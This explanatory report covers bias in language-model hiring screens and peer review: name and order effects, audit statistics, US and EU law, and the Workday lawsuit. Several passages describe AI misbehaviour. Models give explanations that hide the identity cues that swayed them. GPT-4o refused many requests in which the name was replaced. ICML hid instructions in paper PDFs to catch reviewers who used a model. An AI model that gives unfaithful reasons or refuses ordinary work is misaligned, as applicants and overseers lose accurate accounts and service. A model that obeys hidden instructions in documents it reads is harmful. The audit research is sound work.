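Deleting the name prevents it from affecting the score. In the Japanese study, software replaced the name with a placeholder, which made the male and female versions of each résumé identical, so any remaining difference in score could only be noise. But the placeholder led GPT-4o to refuse 42% of the requests that contained it, so an employer should check that the model still answers after the name is deleted.

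Real résumés contain clues to ethnicity and sex besides names. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) created 4,000 versions of 100 invented résumés for jobs in Singapore, all without names. Each version's languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies suggested one of four ethnic groups and one of two sexes. Models identified the ethnicity and sex almost perfectly. Gemini 3 Flash could identify ethnicity from languages alone, while activities and hobbies were its main clues to sex.

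The 18 models' choices also differed by group. When résumés were compared in pairs with a version that had none of these details, the win rates of the most and least successful groups differed by an average of 6.5 percentage points. Résumés that suggested the candidate was a Chinese man usually did best, and those that suggested an Indian or Malay candidate did worst. Some activities may be relevant to a job, but the Chinese version also won most often in a further test of four models when only the stated languages differed.

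Deleting the languages listed on a résumé would not hide a candidate's background. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) gave all 620 of their invented Australian résumés the same language entry, "English", and varied only the prose about community work, activities and interests. Nine open models identified the intended background 76% of the time on average. They always succeeded when the clues were explicit, but their success rates ranged from 9% to 69% when the clues were faintest.

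Recognising a candidate's background did not noticeably affect the models' scores. Chen and Xiao estimate that any common difference between minority and Anglo candidates was below 0.13 points on a 100-point scale. However, their candidates met every essential requirement, and most of the models shortlisted all of them. Tan and colleagues gave their candidates small weaknesses, so other details could have more effect.

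An employer could delete the whole activities section, but it may contain evidence of merit, such as running a charity's accounts. The employer would also have to delete it for everyone, because Chen and Xiao's models, when they had to choose, picked a résumé with the section over an otherwise identical one without it about 59% to 65% of the time.

### Reading the model's reasons

A model's explanation can reveal that it overlooked a qualification, but explanations are a poor way to detect bias. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 résumés on which Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision when the name and pronouns changed. None of its explanations mentioned race or sex. It accepted one candidate under the name Tamika Williams, and its stated reason was that skills from military IT work were transferable. It rejected the same candidate under the name Todd Baker, and its stated reasons included a lack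 of experience at modern technology companies.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for such hidden factors. A language model reads 30 applications and suggests features that might affect decisions. For each feature, it then writes two versions of each application, one that emphasises the feature and one that removes or reverses it. The tested model judges both versions and explains its decisions. The method reports a feature if it changes decisions significantly more often in one direction than the other, and if the explanations cite it in no more than 30% of the changed cases.

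In hiring, the method found hidden preferences of about 3 to 5 percentage points. Five of the seven models favoured women, and five favoured candidates with names or other cues associated with Black people. One model, QwQ-32B, also favoured Spanish speakers by 4 points for a job that did not require Spanish. To check the method, Arcuschin and colleagues gave a model secret biases, and the method found 85% of them.

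This method can miss features that the first model does not suggest. The rewritten applications may also differ in more than the intended feature, and a quality check removed 42% of the proposed features for this or similar reasons. A hidden factor may be legitimate, so a person has to decide whether it matters.

Some models mention race and sex in their explanations more often than others. For one race-related feature, Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned race in 67.5% of its ordinary explanations, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. Grok still had a hidden preference of about 3 points for Black-sounding names.

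Asking models for reasons does not reliably reduce bias either. Across Tan and colleagues' 18 models, it slightly increased the average gap between groups, with mixed effects on individual models. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) found no consistent improvement in older models, but asking for reasons made them 15% to 40% less likely to hire anyone.

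Anti-bias instructions can make explanations less useful. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) tested four models on mortgage applications. With a mild anti-bias instruction, the models gave "Other" as a reason more often for applicants from minority neighbourhoods, and the number of comparisons with a significant difference of this kind rose from 20 to 35.

### Fixing one bias and leaving another

A safeguard against one bias can leave others in place. Neither swapping the order of two résumés nor deleting the names addresses both order bias and name bias. An employer who has a panel of models vote to limit self-preference may still reject an applicant because of a résumé's layout.

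A safeguard against one kind of discrimination can also leave another in place. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) tested 29 models on invented candidates whose race, sex and disability status were stated in the prompt. Models trained to follow instructions selected women 13% more often than equally qualified men, and Black candidates 8% more often than white ones. They selected disabled candidates 6% less often than others, a penalty that an edit for race and sex would not be designed to remove.

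Wang and colleagues also tested ten models before and after the second stage of training, a comparison that earlier research on over-correction lacked. The advantages of women and Black candidates grew about fivefold, and the penalty for disability grew to about 2.5 times its earlier size. This is better evidence that the second stage causes the preference for women and Black candidates.

However, the models had barely responded to qualifications before that training, and afterwards they gave qualifications 3.4 to 4.5 times as much weight. Part of the increase in bias therefore came from the models responding more to candidates' details in general. Relative to qualifications, sex and race gained some weight, while disability lost some.

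The training data may explain why disability fared worse, though the evidence is only a correlation. In the safety data for Olmo 3, an open model, texts that supported equality for disabled people were 34% less common than texts that supported sex equality and 40% less common than texts that supported racial equality.

Attempts to remove one bias can also make a model worse in other areas. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) found that techniques aimed at racial bias lowered models' average score on occupations by 3.2 points. The score combines language quality with freedom from stereotypes.

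### A minimal audit

An employer or conference therefore has to test for each bias separately, with every safeguard switched on. The test should use the real instructions, job description and model version, because Karvonen and Marks found their largest gaps only with the longer prompts. It should include some pairs of candidates in which one is known to be stronger and some in which both are equal. Castleman and colleagues' method can produce both kinds from an employer's own advertisements, but someone should read a sample, because they had to remove four of the 80 pairs they checked by hand.

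| Effect | What the auditor changes | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Nothing; the same request goes in again | Answers that change |
| Order | The candidates' places, with labels alternated | Winners that change, and wins for first place |
| Framing | The wording of the request, then the layout of the documents | Decisions that change, and losses by the stronger candidate |
| Identity | Names and pronouns, then colleges and activities; for papers, authors and institutions | Changes in each direction |
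| Authorship | Whether a person, the evaluating model or another model wrote the text, with the facts unchanged | Wins for each writer |

If 10% of answers change when the auditor repeats the same request and 12% change when the auditor swaps the candidates' order, order explains little of the instability.

The auditor should also allow ties in one version of the test. When Chen and Xiao forbade ties, minority candidates in one comparison appeared to be selected at 39% of the rate of Anglo candidates. When they allowed ties, most models rated at least 94% of pairs as ties, and the disparity disappeared. An employer whose software forbids ties could still get unequal results.

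### How many comparisons are enough?

Suppose the auditor wants to know whether a model chooses women more than half the time from equally qualified pairs. If the true share is *p*, the number of independent choices needed for an 80% chance of a significant result is

*n* = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(*p*(1 − *p*))) / (*p* − 0.5)]².

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power. For a share of 53%, the top of the fraction is about 1.40 and the bottom is 0.03, so the formula gives about 2,200 choices.

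| True share | Choices needed |
|---|---|
| 51% | 19,600 |
| 53% | 2,200 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 190 |

An auditor who runs several tests needs more choices, because each test adds a chance of a false alarm. With five tests, the auditor could lower the significance level for each from 5% to 1%, and would then need about 3,200 choices to detect a 53% share.

Choices about the same résumé or job are not fully independent. If each job contributes *m* choices with a correlation of *r*, the required number of choices is multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. With four choices per job and a correlation of 0.2, the 2,200 becomes about 3,500. Gao and colleagues therefore treated the four pairs for each job posting as a cluster when they calculated their margins of error.

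When a model answers yes or no about each applicant, a gap can come only from pairs in which the two applicants get different answers. In Gao and colleagues' audit, GPT-3.5 Turbo invited only the white applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443. The difference, 510 of 24,024 pairs, is a gap of 2.12 percentage points. Detecting a gap of one point would take about 5,800 independent pairs if the answers differed in 7.4% of them, as they did for GPT-5.4-mini, but about 1,800 if they differed in 2.3%, as they did for Gemma 4 31B.

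A system can be biased even if an audit finds no statistically significant gap. With 2,200 choices, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points, so if the observed share is 50%, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 52%. Auditors should decide before the test how large a gap is acceptable, and report this range with the result.

### Checks during use

Employers have reason to test hiring software themselves. Raghavan and colleagues (2020), cited in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), found that vendors often lacked evidence for their claims to have reduced bias.

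A test before launch can quickly become outdated, because biases have changed from one model version to the next. The employer should repeat the test whenever the model, the instructions or the type of job changes. Sending the model the same small set of test applications every week could also reveal changes that the vendor has not announced.

Invented applications cannot include every way real applicants reveal who they are. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) warns that a language model asked to add identity cues may produce stereotypes, and recommends also monitoring real applications. The employer can compare groups' selection rates for each position and investigate large gaps by testing matched versions of the applications involved. Rates by disability or race are available only if enough applicants disclose this information, so matched tests may be the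 only evidence for some groups.

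## What do the law and conference rules require?

American law restricts hiring practices that disadvantage a protected group, but few rules require an employer to test a model for bias. The law also gives little protection against a model that chooses arbitrarily without favouring any group. The European Union's AI Act goes further by setting accuracy standards for recruitment systems. Peer review rules mostly concern confidentiality and who is responsible for the review.

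### Treatment and impact

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars American employers from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Other federal laws cover disability, and age for people 40 and over. An employer can break these laws by treating people differently because of their group (disparate treatment) or by using a neutral-looking practice that disadvantages one group more than others (disparate impact).

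The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company had required a high-school education or a pass in an intelligence test, which excluded more Black applicants, although neither requirement was significantly related to doing the job well. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out the three steps that such a case now follows:

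1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

A matched audit could help an applicant with the first step, but the applicant would still have to show an effect on real decisions. For the third step, the applicant might propose deleting names, as long as the model still identified good candidates.

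Title VII protects every individual, so an employer also faces a legal risk if its model favours women or Black applicants, as many recent models have in audits.

### The four-fifths rule

In 1978, four federal bodies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the guidelines, it is evidence of adverse impact if a group's selection rate is below four fifths of the rate of the group with the highest rate. Bommasani and colleagues applied this test to pymetrics.

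Suppose an employer shortlists 300 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 250 of 1,000 from group B. The selection rates are 30% and 25%, a ratio of 0.83, so the employer passes the four-fifths (0.8) test. If it had shortlisted only 230 people from group B, the ratio would be 0.77 and it would fail.

The ratio doesn't depend on the number of applicants. With 1,000 in each group, selection rates of 30% and 25% pass the four-fifths test, but the difference has a p-value of about 0.01, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With 100 in each group, rates of 30% and 23% fail the test, but the p-value is about 0.26. The guidelines therefore treat four fifths as a rule of thumb. A smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if the numbers are small. The employer also has to choose which results to combine, since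 a total can hide unequal results in separate jobs.

### Are the federal guidelines still in force?

The guidelines may soon disappear. On 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on law, told the EEOC that the guidelines were unconstitutional. It argued that they pressure employers to base decisions on race to avoid unequal results. In its view, employers should only have to show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and the law should presume that selection procedures are related to the job.

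Former leaders of the federal equal-employment agencies rejected this reading. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, they said Supreme Court decisions have long let both kinds of claim stand without constitutional conflict. They also objected that the opinion relies heavily on a concurrence by Justice Antonin Scalia that no other justice joined.

The opinion described the guidelines as "still in effect". Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal to rescind them went to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027. On that timetable, the guidelines would remain in force in December 2026. The government's personnel agency has already removed them from federal hiring regulations, effective 31 July, but the law firm NT Lakis expects this to have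 little practical effect on private employers.

Withdrawing the guidelines would not end liability for disparate impact, which Congress wrote into Title VII in 1991, as Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out. But the EEOC now gives priority to disparate treatment over disparate impact, according to AGG's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC’s Rescission of Affirmative Action*. Applicants who complain of disparate impact will therefore depend more on private lawsuits.

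### Mobley v. Workday

The most important of these lawsuits is against Workday, a software vendor. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023 after applying for more than 100 jobs through its software and receiving only rejections. Some came within hours, as the radio station Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026) reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*. Mobley's résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black institution, which the plaintiffs say could have indicated his race. Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but let the disparate-impact claims proceed.

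Three rulings in 2026 affect other vendors and employers:

- **Age.** On 6 March, Lin held that job applicants, and not only employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age law. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, notes that many courts had already accepted such claims. In July, Lin refused to let Workday appeal the point early, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.
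- **Test results.** On 29 May, a magistrate judge ruled that Workday need not hand over its bias-testing data. Workday's lawyers had curated the data, so attorney-client privilege protected it, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*. A company can therefore test its model through its lawyers and keep the results from the people it rejected.
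- **Vendors.** On 22 June, Lin let claims under California's civil-rights law proceed. Workday had argued that its liability depended on that of the employers using its software. Lin held that a vendor can be directly liable for its own part in regulated hiring decisions, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*.

None of these rulings found that the software discriminated. In September, the plaintiffs asked the court to certify the case as a class action. On 10 November, Workday opposed that request and asked the court to break up a separate group of more than 15,000 people with age claims. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes both filings. Lin will hear the arguments on 9 March 2027.

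The dispute concerns three features, which compare résumés with job postings, measure how well applications match a job, and find past applicants for recruiters. Workday says employers turn these features on, configure them and make the decisions. It also says there is no evidence that the software scored most of the 15,000. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data did not include it, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections.

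Workday adds that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features are fair, because most applicants would report rejection or silence whether or not the software was biased. Employers using Workday received more than 356 million applications in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, about one for every 13 applications. For the same reason, a long run of rejections does not prove discrimination. A matched test on the original applications would be more informative.

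### State, city and European rules

New York City's Local Law 144 comes closest to requiring the kind of audit described in earlier sections. An independent auditor must calculate either selection rates or the rates at which applicants score above the median, and compare them by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio between groups' rates, so an employer can comply even if the published results are poor. It does not require tests for bias related to age, disability or the order of candidates. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that penalties can reach $1,500 a day per violation, but that a December 2025 audit by the state comptroller criticised enforcement.

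| Rule | Whom it binds | Main requirements | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Employers and employment agencies whose tool replaces or substantially assists human judgement | Yearly independent audit, published summary, notice to applicants | Enforced since July 2023 |
| California, civil-rights regulations | Employers with at least five employees, and their agents | No discrimination through automated systems; records kept for four years | October 2025 |
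| Illinois, HB 3773 | Employers | No AI use with a discriminatory effect; notice that they use AI | January 2026 |
| Connecticut, SB 5 | Employers | No use of AI as a defence against discrimination claims | October 2026 |
| California, privacy regulations | Businesses under the state's privacy law whose systems replace, or nearly replace, human decisions | Notice before use, access to information and, in some cases, a way to opt out | January 2027 |

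California's civil-rights regulations do not require an audit, but a court may consider whether an employer tested for bias and how it responded to the results. This gives employers a reason to test, although the Workday ruling shows that applicants may not see the results.

Colorado's SB 24-205, passed in 2024, required developers and employers to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. It also required most employers to assess their systems every year, explain adverse decisions and offer an appeal. The legislature later postponed the law's start from February to June 2026.

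The EU's AI Act classes systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. The company that supplies such a system must manage its risks, examine its training and test data for bias, keep technical records and design it so that people can oversee it. The system must also be appropriately accurate and robust. An employer that uses the system must assign competent people to oversee it and tell applicants that it helps make decisions about them. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. Employers in Colorado and the EU should check the current official text for the start date.

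### Arbitrary choices that treat groups alike

The employer who shortlisted 300 people from group A and 250 from group B passed the four-fifths test with a ratio of 0.83. Suppose the employer reverses the order of the résumés and runs the model again. In group A, 100 people drop off the shortlist and 100 others replace them. In group B, 80 drop off and 80 others replace them. The selection rates are still 30% and 25%, so the ratio is still 0.83, but 360 people have a different result because of where their résumés appeared.

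Self-preference can be just as hard to see. Suppose half of each group used the employer's model to write their résumés, and the model shortlists those people twice as often as the rest. In group A, 40% of those who used the model and 20% of the others are shortlisted, or 30% overall. In group B, the figures are 33% and 17%, or 25% overall, so the ratio between the groups is still 0.83.

The ratio stays the same only because both groups used the model equally often. If 60% of group A and 40% of group B had used it, the shortlisting rates would be 32% and 23%, and the ratio would fall to 0.73. Order can also affect groups differently if the employer lists applicants alphabetically and surnames differ between the groups.

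American discrimination law offers applicants little help when the effect falls equally on all groups. In *Griggs*, the Supreme Court condemned "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary barriers" to employment, but only where they discriminate on a forbidden ground. The Office of Legal Counsel would limit disparate-impact liability to irrational or arbitrary practices. Choosing the first résumé in a list might well be such a practice, but an applicant would still need to show that it harmed a protected group.

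Employers have a strong argument against wider regulation. They have always been free to make poor hiring decisions. A manager may prefer a firm handshake or stop reading after the twentieth résumé, and Title VII does not prohibit this unless a protected characteristic is involved. Employers who pick weak applicants also harm their own business. If the law required every rejection to be rational, courts would have to decide who was the best candidate for millions of jobs.

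Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman accept much of this reply in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022). They argue that an arbitrary decision by one employer is usually not a moral wrong, but that the problem changes when many employers use the same algorithm. An applicant rejected by one manager for a silly reason can apply elsewhere, but a widely used model may be an obstacle at every company.

This argument applies better to a model's bias against a writing style than to an order effect, which would usually harm different people each time unless employers all list applicants in the same way. The case for regulating order effects therefore depends more on honesty and cost. Employers present screening as an assessment of merit, applicants cannot see that their place in a list mattered, and a vendor can test for the effect cheaply.

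A law could require such a test and still leave hiring decisions to employers. The EU's accuracy and robustness requirements are a step toward this, because they apply even when no one has shown harm to a protected group. But they do not specify an acceptable flip rate, so their effect on unstable rankings will depend on technical standards and enforcement.

### What reviewers may do with a model

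Funders and journals have generally been stricter than machine-learning conferences. In June 2023, the US National Institutes of Health, a major funder of medical research, banned reviewers from using generative AI to analyse grant applications or write critiques. It did so mainly to protect confidentiality, because a reviewer who pastes an application into an online tool cannot know where the text will go.

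*Science* gave the same reason for barring reviewers from using AI to write their reviews. The *Nature* journals have asked reviewers not to upload manuscripts to generative AI tools and to declare any use of AI in evaluating them. A reviewer who runs a model on a private computer avoids most of the confidentiality problem but could still pass on the model's biases.

ICLR 2026 allowed reviewers to use language models if they disclosed it, and held them responsible for everything they submitted. Reviewers who broke the rules risked having their own papers rejected. ICML 2026 banned language models for some reviewers and let others use them for limited help, but not to judge the paper.

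ICML enforced the ban by hiding instructions in the papers' PDF files that told a language model to include certain phrases in its review. A reviewer who gave the file to a model and pasted in the answer would probably submit those phrases too. In March 2026, ICML announced that it had rejected 497 papers because the reviewers responsible for them had broken the ban. This method could not detect reviewers who asked a model for its opinion and then wrote the review themselves.

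Conference organisers use language models in ways they don't allow reviewers to. ICLR 2025 used a model to send some reviewers private suggestions about vague or unprofessional comments in their drafts. The AI reviews at AAAI-26 included no scores or acceptance recommendations, which left the decision to people.

These policies control who uses a model and for what, but they do not require testing whether the model treats papers fairly. Leaving out the score keeps a biased rating out of the average, but the comments can still be biased, since a paper's confident tone can sway them too.
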